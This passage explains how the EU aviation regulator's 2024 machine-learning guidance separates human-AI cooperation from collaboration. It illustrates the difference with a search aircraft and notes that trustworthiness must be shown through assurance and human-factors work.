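Civil regulators need a more precise definition of teaming because they have to decide what evidence a manufacturer must provide. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes two kinds of teaming, cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach the person's own goal, and the division of tasks is fixed in advance. In collaboration, the person and the AI share a goal and an understanding of the situation, and they can change who does what as they work. Chiou and Lee use "cooperation" differently, to mean giving something up when goals differ.

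The pilot's aircraft would be cooperating if it always searched the open valleys and left the woods to her. It would be collaborating if it detected that she was overloaded and offered to take over searching the woods. The agency requires more of a collaborating system, including the ability to propose a better plan and accept a new division of tasks. These requirements resemble directability and responsivity.

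The agency nevertheless treats trustworthiness as something a manufacturer must demonstrate through analysis, assurance of the learning process and attention to human factors. It does not require goodwill between the pilot and the software. Airline pilots may fly with a different colleague and a different aircraft each day, so standard procedures have to let people who have never met work as a team. The procedures will have to do the same for any AI that joins the crew.
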